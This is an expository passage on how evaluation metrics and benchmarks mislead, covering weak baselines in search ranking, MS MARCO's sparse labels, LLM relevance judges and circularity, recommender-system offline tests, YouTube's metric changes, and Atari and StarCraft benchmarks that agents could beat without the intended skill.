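### Why gains on weak baselines don't carry over

Weak baselines would matter less if any technique that helped a poor system also helped a good one. Armstrong's group tested this by switching standard techniques on and off in one search engine, and found that the gains added up on average but not always. The gains from two techniques may fail to add up because the techniques overlap. For example, if both find documents that express the query in different words, the second will find few that the first missed.

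Kharazmi and colleagues tested newer techniques, which rearrange results so that the top of the list covers several meanings of the query. They applied nine variants to the output of 71 systems entered in TREC and grouped the systems as weak, medium or strong. One variant significantly improved six of the 19 weak systems but none of the ten strong ones, four of which it made significantly worse. The strong systems still had room to improve, because an ideal rearrangement of the same documents would have scored about 24% higher on average than the nine variants did. Seven papers from 2010 to 2012 had proposed or improved such techniques, and none of their baselines was in the strong group.

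### The neural methods of 2018

By 2018 it was fashionable to rank documents with neural networks. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, Jimmy Lin (2018; not the Lin who devised ROUGE) suspected that the pattern Armstrong had found was recurring. He ran an old method, RM3, on the data used in two new neural papers. RM3 searches once, adds characteristic words from the top results to the query, and searches again. After careful tuning, it reached an AP of 0.297, the same as the best neural model in one paper. On the other paper's split of the data, it scored 0.299 and the neural model scored 0.272.

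Lin thought researchers put most of their effort into tuning their own method, because every improvement to the baseline makes their contribution look smaller. Researchers working on recommender systems had the same habit. Lin did not accuse anyone of cheating.

Two papers are only anecdotal evidence, so *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) repeated Armstrong's survey on one collection, Robust04, which TREC released in 2004. It found 109 papers with usable scores, 18 of which used neural methods. The median TREC entry that used only topic titles had scored 0.258, and the best entry of any kind had scored 0.333.

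| Result on Robust04 | Papers (of 109) |
|---|---|
| Baseline below the median TREC entry | 36 |
| Best result below the median TREC entry | 25 |
| Best result below RM3 with default settings | 65 |
| Best result above the best TREC entry | 6 |

The highest score, 0.369, was from 2009. The neural papers were no better than the rest, since eight of the 18 used a baseline below the median and 12 had a best score below that of untuned RM3.

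Yang and colleagues then tested whether five neural models could improve a strong baseline by reordering its results. The baseline, a tuned RM3 system, scored 0.303. Four of the models made no significant difference. The fifth, DRMM, raised the score to 0.315, and the gain remained significant after correcting for testing several models. The experiment covered only one toolkit's versions of these models, trained only on the TREC judgements, and companies that could train on millions of users' clicks might have done better. But Lin, Nogueira and Yates report in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) that another group reached the same result with more models and entirely different code.

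### Gains that did add up

In October 2018 Google released BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of general text. Researchers could adapt it to other tasks with fairly little extra training. In January 2019 Nogueira and Cho used it to rank search results, and other groups soon followed.

These gains appeared on the collection where the older neural models had struggled. One of the last papers that Yang and colleagues added to their survey combined BERT with existing ranking models. It reported 0.538 on nDCG@20, a metric that gives most credit to relevant documents near the top of the first 20. Yang's tuned baseline scored 0.451, and DRMM raised it to 0.472. The experiments weren't identical, but the BERT result's lead over the baseline is several times larger than DRMM's gain. The best neural result in the survey by average precision, 0.328, was still below the TREC record.

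Within a year, Lin publicly recanted in *The neural hype, justified!*, written for the December 2019 issue of the journal that had carried his complaint. His test in 2018 had been whether new methods could beat a well-tuned old one. Because he had set that test in advance, he had good reason to change his mind when models like BERT passed it.

Progress was also easier to follow by then because many researchers had moved to a shared leaderboard. An entry reached the top only by beating the best previous one, so each new gain added to the earlier ones. This made weak baselines much less of a problem, but researchers now depended on the leaderboard's labels.

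### MS MARCO and its single answers

Microsoft built the leaderboard from the MS MARCO dataset. In its main task, a system must search 8.8 million short passages for the answer to a question that someone typed into Bing. TREC collections typically have dozens of topics with many judged documents for each, whereas MS MARCO has more than 500,000 questions for training and nearly 7,000 each for development and testing. With so many questions, annotators could do little work on each, and 94% of the development questions have only one passage labelled as relevant. The leaderboard ranks systems by mean reciprocal rank within the top ten results (MRR@10), so a system gets full credit on such a question only if it puts that passage first.

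Each label was meant to mark a passage that contained an answer, not necessarily the best one. Assessors picked it from ten passages chosen by Bing. They didn't have to find every good passage among the ten, and they never saw the millions of others.

In November 2018 the first official baseline, which used methods from the 1990s, scored 0.167 on the test questions. By September 2020 the record was 0.439. Researchers reading the output then began to notice that the systems' top results often looked better than the labelled answers. Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*.

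Arabzadeh and colleagues took a BERT-based system that had fallen to 30th place and ran it on all 6,980 development questions. Its top passage matched the labelled passage for 1,868 questions and differed for the other 5,112. For each of the 5,112, a crowd worker saw the two passages side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better answered the question. Workers chose the system's passage 59% of the time. The researchers called the system "better than perfect" because people would have preferred its top results to those of a hypothetical system that always put the labelled passage first, which would have a perfect score of 1.

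Crowd workers make mistakes, so the experiment included a comparison whose answer was easier to predict. When the system's top choice was also the labelled passage, workers compared it with the system's second choice and preferred it 66% of the time. If the top choice was always better, about a third of the workers' choices were errors. Random errors push any result towards 50%, so the true preference for the system's passages was probably stronger than 59%.

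### What new labels did to the ranking

To see whether this affected the leaderboard, Arabzadeh and colleagues collected the top passages that 11 leading systems returned for 500 questions, added the official label, and had workers compare every pair. The passage that won the most comparisons became the new label. The 4,210 comparisons cost about $1,000. Some of the resulting scores are below.

| System (leaderboard rank) | MRR@10, official labels | MRR@10, new labels |
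|---|---|---|
| A (3rd) | 0.401 | 0.507 |
| B (4th) | 0.395 | 0.564 |
| C (5th) | 0.388 | 0.583 |
| F (11th) | 0.370 | 0.570 |
| I (30th) | 0.354 | 0.546 |
| Hypothetical perfect system | 1 | 0.332 |

The hypothetical system's fall to 0.332 looks worse than it is, because real systems also get partial credit for ranking the new label second or third. In direct comparisons of top passages, which are fairer, nine of the 11 systems beat the official labels more often than not, three of them by a statistically significant margin. System A, which had the highest official score, was one of the two that did not. This would be expected if A had learned the labellers' habits rather than what makes a good answer, but one system is not enough evidence to establish that.

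Over all 16 systems for which Arabzadeh and colleagues had results, including some from far down the leaderboard, the old and new rankings agreed fairly well. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of systems and 0 when they agree on only half, was 0.65. But as with BLEU, agreement among the top systems was close to chance. The rankings disagreed on 19 of the 45 pairs among the ten highest-placed systems, and coin tosses would give about 22 disagreements.

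The new labels also have faults, because only some of the systems contributed passages to the pool that was judged. A system outside that group could still lose credit for finding a better passage that nobody had compared. With 500 questions, the differences between systems ranked next to each other are also uncertain. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the old ranking was wrong than that the new one is right.

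The progress since 2018 was still mostly real. TREC had run its own contest on MS MARCO data with pooled and much fuller judgements, and BERT-style models did well there too, although the leaderboard's top entry ranked lower. The labels were good enough to distinguish a system that scored 0.17 from one that scored 0.40, but they stopped working when systems began to find better passages than the labellers had. Arabzadeh and colleagues proposed a fix that takes little effort: have people compare each new top passage with the currently labelled one, and replace the label if they prefer the new one.

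### The organisers' rules

MS MARCO's organisers worried mostly about its leaderboard, where teams submit one after another and every score reveals something about the hidden test labels. At TREC, every team submits by the same deadline, without seeing the others' results. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022) describe what they saw teams do and how they responded in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*.

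Some teams submitted under vague names from throwaway accounts and revealed who they were only if the score was good. From about the end of 2020 the organisers banned anonymous entries, though a team could hide its name for up to nine months while a paper was under review. They also limited each team to two submissions in 30 days and asked teams not to submit entries that differed only in a random seed or a minor setting. They broke with TREC's custom of publishing every submission because a team could have combined the leading entries into a new winner without contributing a new idea.

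The organisers admit that they made most of these rules after a problem had appeared, so early entries faced looser rules than later ones. Sharing code also caused an unexpected problem. Once the leading team published its program, others could rerun it with small changes until one of them scored well by chance, and together they were unintentionally tuning on the test set.

Lin and colleagues found little sign of serious damage. An earlier analysis had shown that the rankings hardly changed when the test questions were resampled. On a companion leaderboard for whole documents, the gap between development and test scores had grown moderately, which may mean teams were overfitting to the development questions. Lin and colleagues had discussed replacing the hidden questions every few months but had not done it. New questions would stop the leaks, but they would also need better labels.

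### Language models as assessors

Labeling more documents would solve much of this problem, but human labeling is slow and expensive. Search researchers have therefore begun using large language models to judge whether a document is relevant to a query. A model could label every document that a new system retrieves, so none would have to count as irrelevant just because nobody had read it.

Many of the search systems being tested now use language models too. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) points out that ranking and judging are nearly the same task, since both require predicting how relevant a document is. When one model does both, its ranking may get an inflated score, a problem researchers call circularity.

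Suppose two systems each answer 100 queries, and people would approve of each system's top result for 70 of them. System X uses the same model as the judge, and system Y does not. The judge accepts all the good results. X's 30 bad results came first because its model scored them too highly, so the judge tends to make the same errors and accepts, say, 25 of them. It accepts only five of Y's. X then scores 95 and Y scores 75, although people would find them equally good. In the extreme case, a team that sorts its results by the judge's ratings gets the best score those documents allow, regardless of what people think of the results.

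There is much less evidence of how large the effect is in practice. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* cites several warnings about circularity but notes a lack of empirical studies. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines another fault in the judges, their tendency to rate documents too highly. This tendency would distort rankings most if a judge overrated mainly the documents that similar models retrieve.

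Researchers who use these judges acknowledge the risk of circularity and try to design around it. *TRUE* (2025) uses OpenAI's o1 to write the reasoning for a judgement and models from Meta's LLaMA family to assign the grade. Its labels were about as good as those of existing methods, though they bunched in the middle of the scale, which lowered the scores that depend on rank. Using two models makes the judge less dependent on either one's errors. But the judge and the systems it scores can share a model family, so a team whose search system uses a LLaMA model could still benefit. There are also contests for judges, as there are for translation metrics, and *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) uses data from one, the LLMJudge challenge.

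Another defence is that individual labels don't matter much as long as the systems end up in the right order. After all, TREC's human assessors disagree with one another too. *NormasTCU* (2026) introduces a Brazilian Portuguese search collection in which several language models, each with several prompts, graded 812 pairs of queries and documents that human annotators had also graded. The study compares the labels pair by pair and checks whether the labels produce consistent rankings of search systems.

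This is the right comparison, but a high overall agreement between rankings could still conceal circularity. Suppose a judge wrongly moves one of 20 systems from tenth place to first because that system uses the judge's own model, but leaves the others in order. Kendall's tau would still be 0.91. To detect this, researchers need human labels both for systems that share the judge's model and for systems that don't, so they can check whether the systems that share it rank higher under the judge than under the human labels.

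## Recomputing the score and comparing it with live users: recommender systems

Recommender systems choose films, products or videos for people who have not typed a query. They are harder to evaluate than search engines because an assessor can judge whether a document answers a question, but only the user knows whether she would enjoy a film. Researchers therefore rely mostly on offline evaluation, scoring a system on recorded data instead of trying it on live users. They hide some of the items that people rated, bought or watched, and test how well the system predicts the hidden items.

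Between 2006 and 2020, critics challenged what researchers built recommender systems to predict, how they calculated the score and which baselines they used. Companies with millions of users could also compare offline scores with the results of live experiments, which academic researchers can rarely run.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to anyone who could make its rating predictions 10% more accurate. It released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. Teams had to predict another 2.8 million, and the metric was the root mean squared error (RMSE):

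RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

A lower RMSE is better. Because of the squaring, one error of two stars counts as much as four errors of one star.

Netflix split the hidden ratings at random into two sets and, as Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* explains, did not tell teams which ratings were in which set. Teams could submit once a day and saw their score on one set, while the other set decided the winner. The team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won in 2009 with an RMSE of 0.8567, 10.06% better than Netflix's own system. A rival team matched that score to four decimal places but had submitted 20 minutes later.

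The contest measured rating prediction well, but a service that shows people ten films needs to find the right ten, and predicting their exact star ratings hardly matters. Suppose a customer would give three films 5, 4 and 1 stars. One system predicts 4.4, 4.5 and 1.0. Its RMSE is 0.45, but it recommends the wrong film first. Another predicts 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0. Its RMSE is 1.0, more than twice as bad, but it puts all three films in the right order.

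Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010), in *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*, found that algorithms with a lower RMSE were often no better at picking the few items a user would like best. Koren had been on the winning Netflix team. A crude method that recommended the same popular items to everyone did almost as well as sophisticated personalised ones. This result also exposed a weakness in the ranking test. A few very popular items make up much of what people choose, so a system can score well by recommending little else.

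Netflix had reached a similar view of its own metric. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), an account from inside the company, calls RMSE a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate than the quality of recommendations. A year into the contest, Netflix took the two best algorithms from the leading team's combination of 107. Blended, they had an RMSE of 0.88, achieving about three-quarters of the improvement that eventually won. Engineers adapted them to handle 5 billion ratings and put them into production.

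Netflix did not deploy the final winning entry, which combined hundreds of models. According to Amatriain, the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work, and the company's interest had moved beyond predicting ratings. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that a star rating had been the main sign that a customer had watched a DVD. With streaming, Netflix recorded what people watched, when they stopped and which recommendations they ignored.

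Netflix never implemented the final ensemble that won the prize, but it was still using algorithms from the contest in 2015. The prize is sometimes remembered as a waste of money, partly because of headlines such as Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* (2012). The metric was most useful early on, when large gains were available. People rate the same film inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, and Amatriain notes that the prize threshold was fairly close to that limit. The last two years of work therefore went into improving a metric that was near saturation and already becoming less relevant to the product.

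### Ranking against 100 random items

Researchers increasingly replaced rating prediction with a ranking test. They hide one item that a user chose, have the system rank it among items the user did not choose, and count a hit if it is in the top ten. The hit rate is the share of tests that produce a hit, and it equals recall when each user has one hidden item.

Ranking a whole catalogue for every user takes a lot of computation, so many researchers ranked the hidden item against a small random sample. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) lists the 2010 paper by Cremonesi and colleagues, which had helped to discredit RMSE, among the early users of this shortcut. That paper therefore helped to spread another flawed score. In *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, Rendle (2019) found published tests that used 100 sampled items from catalogues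 of 4,000 to 2 million items. He showed that a sampled score can rank two methods in the wrong order. Krichene and Rendle (2020) developed the argument and proposed corrections in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*.

Their reasoning starts from the probability that a random competitor ranks above the hidden item, which is (r − 1)/(n − 1) if the hidden item's true rank is r in a catalogue of n items. Suppose the catalogue has 10,000 items and the sample has 100 competitors.

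Method A always ranks the hidden item 100th, so the item never appears in a list of ten and A's true hit rate is 0. But a random competitor has only a 1% chance of ranking above the item, so on average one of the 100 sampled competitors does. The chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million, so A's sampled hit rate is about 1.00.

Method B ranks the right item first for 20% of users and 5,000th for the rest. About half of all competitors rank above an item in 5,000th place, so it lands near 50th in the sample. B therefore scores 0.20 on both tests. Only B ever shows a user the right item, but the sampled test gives it about a fifth of A's score.

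The sampled test has turned "top ten" into something like "top thousand", since an item in 1,000th place would count as a hit about 45% of the time. Repeating the test with new samples doesn't help, because the error is systematic. The usual ranking metrics also become more alike as the sample shrinks. With a single competitor, they all reduce to the probability that the hidden item beats a random one, which gives no special weight to the top of the list.

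Krichene and Rendle advise against sampling. For researchers who can't avoid it, their simplest correction estimates the item's true rank before calculating the score. If the item comes in position s among m competitors, the estimate is 1 + (n − 1)(s − 1)/m, rounded down. Applied to methods A and B, the correction gives these hit rates:

| Test | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Full catalogue | 0.00 | 0.20 |
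| 100 competitors | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 competitors, corrected | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 competitors | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 competitors, corrected | 0.00 | 0.20 |

With 100 competitors, even the corrected score is highest for the wrong method. A sample that small too often fails to distinguish an item in first place from one in 100th. Ranking the methods correctly requires both a larger sample and the correction.

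Methods A and B are extreme, but Krichene and Rendle also found the problem with real recommenders on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. On metrics that emphasise the top of the list, uncorrected sampling made the worst recommender look the best, however often they repeated the test. The corrected scores varied more from one sample to the next but put the recommenders in the right order more often.

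Other researchers soon reported similar results. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) compared how methods rank under sampled and full evaluation, and advised against sampling on small datasets, where it saves little time. Sampled metrics remained in use, though. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) calls them problematic but still reports them where it compares its results with those of the original BERT4Rec paper, which used them.

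The main defence of sampling is practical, because real catalogues often contain tens of millions of items, as *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* points out. The paper calls the dispute a major controversy. It works on better corrections but concedes that even the best may not recover an accurate score for the top of the list.

### Re-running the neural methods

Around the time of Rendle's work, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined the baselines. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, they collected 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, each proposing a neural network for recommending a short list of items. They looked for the code and data, wrote to the papers' authors if anything was missing and waited 30 days for an answer. They could reproduce seven of the 18.

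They then compared each of the seven with simple baselines, using the test from its own paper. One baseline recommends items that appeal to the same people as the items a user has already chosen. The group tried 35 settings of each baseline on each dataset, because the original papers often gave little sign that anyone had tuned the baselines.

Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh, Mult-VAE, scored 10% to 20% higher than the best simple baseline but did not consistently beat SLIM, a well-tuned linear method from 2011. An extended study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reproduced 12 neural methods and found that simpler methods could outperform 11 of them.

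On one dataset of product reviews, recommending the most popular items to everyone had a hit rate of 0.66, compared with 0.50 for a neural method that had been published without that baseline. Another method, SpectralCF, beat every baseline by a large margin on its published division into training and test data, but that test set contained far more popular items than a random division would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random divisions, SpectralCF fell slightly below the popularity baseline. They asked SpectralCF's authors about the discrepancy and received no explanation.

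Many of these gains came from weak baselines, as in the search papers that Armstrong's group surveyed in 2009. In recommender research, a weak method could also become the next paper's baseline. Several recent papers had compared their networks with an earlier network, neural collaborative filtering, and treated beating it as progress.

### Neural collaborative filtering

That method was meant to improve on matrix factorisation, which had done well in the Netflix Prize. Matrix factorisation describes each user and each item with a list of numbers. It predicts how much a user will like an item by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, an operation called the dot product. For a user described by (2, −1) and a film described by (3, 1), the prediction is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (2017) argued that the dot product was too simple and replaced it with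 a neural network that learned how to combine the numbers.

*Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with the same two datasets, published test data and scoring code, but tuned matrix factorisation properly. The hit rates were as follows.

| Method | MovieLens | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.4535 | 0.2740 |
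| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.7093 | 0.8777 |
| SLIM | 0.7162 | 0.8679 |
| Tuned matrix factorisation | 0.7294 | 0.8895 |

The neural method's original scores also had an unfair advantage, because its developers had used the test set to decide when to stop training. Matrix factorisation beat nearly all of those scores too.

In theory the network should have done at least as well, since a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product. But Rendle and colleagues found that learning the dot product accurately takes a large network and a lot of data. A dot product is also much faster to use in a live service, because efficient methods exist for finding the highest-scoring items among millions.

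They acknowledged that the neural method might do better with more careful tuning or on other data. In a theoretical reply, *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering* (2021), Xu, Ruan and colleagues concluded that the two approaches can represent similar functions and that which one does better depends on the setting. Neither point makes the 2017 comparison fair, because it tested a tuned network against a poorly tuned rival.

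But these hit rates came from ranking each hidden item against 100 random ones, the procedure that Krichene and Rendle warned against. Rendle and colleagues kept it so that their scores could be compared with the original ones. Their experiment shows that the network had no advantage on its original test, but not which method gives people better recommendations. The same caution applies to some of the Milan group's comparisons, which also kept each paper's original test.

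### Offline scores and live experiments

Netflix tests new algorithms more directly. It randomly assigns some members to a new algorithm and others to the current one, usually for two to six months, then compares how many cancel and how much they watch. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe a test of two lists of titles similar to the series *House of Cards*. The list that leaned towards popular titles did better with members, although the other looked more relevant and included the original version of the series.

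Netflix uses offline tests to choose which algorithms to try in these live tests, called A/B tests. Engineers might train 100 variants of an algorithm on data up to two days ago, then check how highly each one ranks what members have watched since. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say the results predict live performance less well than they would like. The offline test assumes that members would have watched the same things whatever the system recommended. If a new algorithm suggests a film that the current one never showed, few members will have watched it, so the new algorithm gets little credit even if members would have loved the film. Search researchers have the same problem with documents outside the TREC pool, except that in recommender systems the data depends on what the system already in use recommends.

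Netflix still relies heavily on offline tests because live tests are slow and need very large samples. If about half the members in a test stay subscribed, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 2 million members in each group. A live test typically compares only five to ten variants, so Netflix needs a way to narrow down the candidates first. This is a convincing defence of offline scores as long as they only decide what to test next, but when a published paper includes no live test, nothing corrects the score's mistakes.

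Live metrics need checking as well. Hours watched favour a long series over a film, while the number of different titles watched probably favours films too much. Netflix sometimes sees an improvement in retention with no increase in viewing. Because the two should move together, its researchers treat such results as probable luck and run the test again, and the improvement usually disappears.

Most academic researchers have no live service to test on. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite five studies that suggest more accurate recommendations aren't necessarily better received. They also question whether the small gains that researchers compete over make any difference to users.

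### YouTube's change from views to watch time

YouTube had plenty of live users but chose a metric that its uploaders could exploit. Until March 2012, it selected related and recommended videos by the number of clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to recommending a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to its channel.

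Uploaders could win clicks with a misleading title or thumbnail. Bad recommendations could also increase clicks. YouTube's own account, *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), gives the example of a viewer who wants to see a Wimbledon match but keeps clicking on videos of fans talking about it in their bedrooms, adding a view each time. The account dates this discovery to 2011.

YouTube responded by favouring videos that kept people watching, counting time spent on both the video itself and whatever they watched next. Views immediately fell by 20%. One of the people behind the change told Business Insider that he had alternated between pride and panic until the data showed that just as many people were visiting the site. In October, YouTube extended the change to its search results.

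A developer who still judged the system by views would have reversed the change, just as one who trusted BLEU would have rejected Google's better translations. But YouTube's main evidence of success was longer watch time, which the system was now selecting for. The steady number of visitors is better evidence, though it shows only that the change did not drive people away. YouTube also had a commercial reason to favor watch time, since it said that more viewing would give its partners more opportunities to earn revenue.

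Uploaders adapted within months. *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (YouTube, 2012) reports that some made shorter videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others made longer ones to accumulate more minutes. The company warned that neither tactic was reliable, because YouTube measured a video's contribution to the whole viewing session.

A deeper problem with watch time was that people sometimes regret what they watch. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five, which it called "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys, so the company trained a model to predict everyone else's answers. It checks the predictions against real answers held out of the training data. This check can show that the model no longer predicts survey answers accurately, but not that the people who answer differ from those who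 don't.

Satisfaction was also an incomplete target. A viewer may be delighted with a video that claims the Earth is flat, but YouTube decided not to recommend such videos. It had begun demoting sensational tabloid material in 2015, and in 2019 it began demoting what it calls borderline content, such as conspiracy theories. Human evaluators judge a sample of videos by published guidelines, and YouTube uses a model to extend their judgements to the rest. The company reports that this led to a 70% drop in US viewing of borderline videos recommended from channels that people didn't subscribe to. Demoting tabloid material did not reduce total watch time, which rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

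YouTube replaced views with a combination of signals rather than a single metric. It kept clicks and watch time, added surveys, likes and shares, and let human judgements of quality override all of them. Outsiders can't check most of this because the figures come from the company's own accounts.

### Data from the future

Recent academic work has concentrated on another fault in offline tests. The common leave-one-out procedure hides each user's last item and trains on everything else, but users' last items have different dates. If one user made her last purchase in March and the training data includes other people's purchases up to December, the system is trained on data showing which products became popular after March, which no live system could have had when predicting her purchase.

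*SplitLight* (2026), a tool for finding such leaks, detected them in 89% of the test items in a leave-one-out split of Diginetica, a dataset of online shopping sessions. The usual remedy is a global temporal split, which trains on data from before a single date and tests on data from after it. A 2026 thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, notes that recent work recommends this split. Leave-one-out was still in wide use when *Time to Split* (Gusak and Volodkevich, 2025) found that changing the split can change which model performs best. *ORBIT* (2025) provides a shared benchmark with hidden test data to address another way that test answers can influence development.

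Some new papers follow this advice. *Ocean4Rec* (2026), which reorders recommendations for a video service, built its user profiles and candidate lists from data up to 31 March 2026 and tested them on what people did from 1 to 27 April. One of its two sources of candidates was neural collaborative filtering, although Rendle and colleagues had recommended the dot product as the better default six years earlier. This shows that a method can remain standard for years after losing the comparison that made it well known, though the choice is not a flaw in a study of reordering.

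*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) also complicates the case against sampling. It points out that Krichene and Rendle treated the full ranking as the truth, although it rests on incomplete data. Method A ranked the hidden film 100th. If the user would have loved the 99 films above it but had never come across them, A was an excellent recommender and its score of 0 on the full ranking was wrong. A small random sample would contain few of those 99 films, so it would lower A's score less. Sampling might therefore cancel some of the bias in the data. Neither score shows whether the 99 films were good or bad recommendations, because nobody recorded what the user thought of them.

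Parajuli and colleagues used data with far fewer gaps to find out which tests come closest to people's preferences. For MovieLens, 51 active users had said how interested they were in watching films that several algorithms had recommended. The researchers ranked 97 configurations of recommendation models by these judgements, then by ordinary offline tests with a temporal split, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau.

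The best offline test for finding the models that put the most interesting films in the top ten reached a tau of only 0.29, which means it ordered about 65% of pairs of models correctly. That test used 1,000 sampled competitors, with popular films more likely to be drawn. The same test on the full catalogue reached 0.26, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. For the top 100 films, the full-catalogue test did best, at 0.43. The two models that ranked highest on users' judgements came 38th and 40th in that offline test.

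The 51 participants were a small and unusually keen group, and people who say a film looks interesting may not enjoy it. The study also used a Chinese short-video dataset in which 1,411 users had seen nearly all of 3,327 videos. It found that the best offline test depended on the dataset and on what the researchers wanted to predict. Ranking against a sample of items is still not a safe substitute for ranking against all of them, but this evidence suggests that the full ranking is also a weak guide to what people want.

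## Scoring a system that cannot have the skill: game-playing agents, text inference and chatbot judges

The list of popular items that beat a neural recommender is an input-blind baseline, because it uses no information about the user, which the task is supposed to require. If such a baseline scores well above chance, there must be a way to score high on the test without the skill.

Researchers can check a metric by hiding part of the input, training or running a system on what remains, and measuring how well it still scores. This requires no human judges, live users or survey of past papers. Researchers have tried it with agents that play games without seeing them, programs that must compare two sentences but read only one, and chatbots that give every question the same reply.

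### Atari games from memory

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Marc Bellemare and three colleagues introduced in 2013, lets a program play dozens of Atari 2600 games. The program receives the screen image, chooses a joystick action and collects points. Most programs tested on it use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to earn more reward, in this case a higher game score. Researchers wanted a single method that could learn many games, and interest grew quickly after a neural network method called DQN reached human level on a large share of them in 2015.

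The console had no source of randomness, and neither did the ALE. Each game always began in the same state, and the same series of actions produced the same result. A program could therefore score well by finding one good series and replaying it.

Some of the ALE's developers wrote a method called the Brute to exploit its deterministic games. As Machado, Bellemare and colleagues describe in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), the Brute keeps a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried and the points each one earned. Because results never vary, one try is enough to measure a sequence's score. The Brute replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better sequence. It also records the screen, but the earlier actions already determine what the screen will show. In a 2015 comparison, it outscored the best learning method of the time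 on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues responded with a rule they call sticky actions. If the program chooses action a at time t, the console executes:

- a, with probability 0.75
- the action it executed at time t − 1, with probability 0.25

A new action therefore takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% and two frames late 5%. The average delay is a third of a frame, or less than a hundredth of a second. This hardly matters to a player that watches the screen and adjusts, but the delays ruin a memorised sequence. If a sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is only 0.3%.

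Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and DQN on five games with and without the rule. These are the average scores late in training.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

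Without the rule, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders but less than DQN on the other three games. With the rule, the Brute's scores fell by at least 60% on every game, while DQN's changed by no more than 11%. The ALE could be exploited, but DQN had evidently not been relying on memorised sequences, at least in these games.

Other researchers had already tried to add randomness, mostly by varying the start. Some began each game with a random number of idle steps, and others began from points in a human player's game. The rest of the game was still deterministic, so methods like the Brute continued to do well, and in Freeway the idle steps made no difference. Replacing some of the player's actions with random ones defeats memorisation, but it also lowers good players' scores. In Q\*bert, for example, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of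 a pyramid. Under sticky actions, a player can usually cancel a dangerous move in time by choosing another. Within about a year, *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, used sticky actions by default.

### StarCraft battles without seeing the enemy

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was meant to require teamwork under uncertainty. Each learning agent controls one soldier in a battle from the video game StarCraft II, sees only its own surroundings and cannot send messages to the others. The metric is the share of battles the team wins against the game's built-in opponent. By 2021 the leading methods were winning nearly every battle on most of SMAC's 14 maps.

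In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found a more basic fault than ordinary saturation, which harder maps would remedy. They retrained two leading methods, MAPPO and QMIX, so that each agent received only its own identity number and the time elapsed in the battle, with no view of its allies or enemies.

MAPPO's blind agents did as well as its sighted ones on four maps, and on several others they won less often but still had high win rates. There were only four maps where neither method could learn a good blind strategy, including one where six soldiers must block a narrow corridor against 24 attackers. On most maps, the same soldiers started in the same positions every time, so a team could largely repeat a fixed series of moves, as the Brute did.

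The agents had some information about their surroundings, because they also received a list of the actions currently open to them. An attack appears on that list only when its target is within range, so the list partly reveals where the enemy is. The agents therefore had almost no information rather than none, but that is a weak defence of a benchmark meant to test how agents respond to what they see.

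Ellis and colleagues also looked at what the sighted agents had learned. QMIX trains a network to estimate how much reward the team can still expect. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce those estimates from how long the battle had lasted, with every feature of the battle hidden, and its error was below 10% on all but two maps.

Their replacement benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes the soldiers' types and starting positions before each battle and gives each type its own sight and attack range. When the researchers repeated both checks on it, blind agents failed to learn a good strategy on any map, even those where sighted agents often won. Hiding all features increased the error in the reward estimates by at least 12% of their average value, compared with at most 7% on the original maps. There was also room for improvement again, since sighted teams won about half their battles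 when the armies matched and very few when 20 soldiers faced 23.

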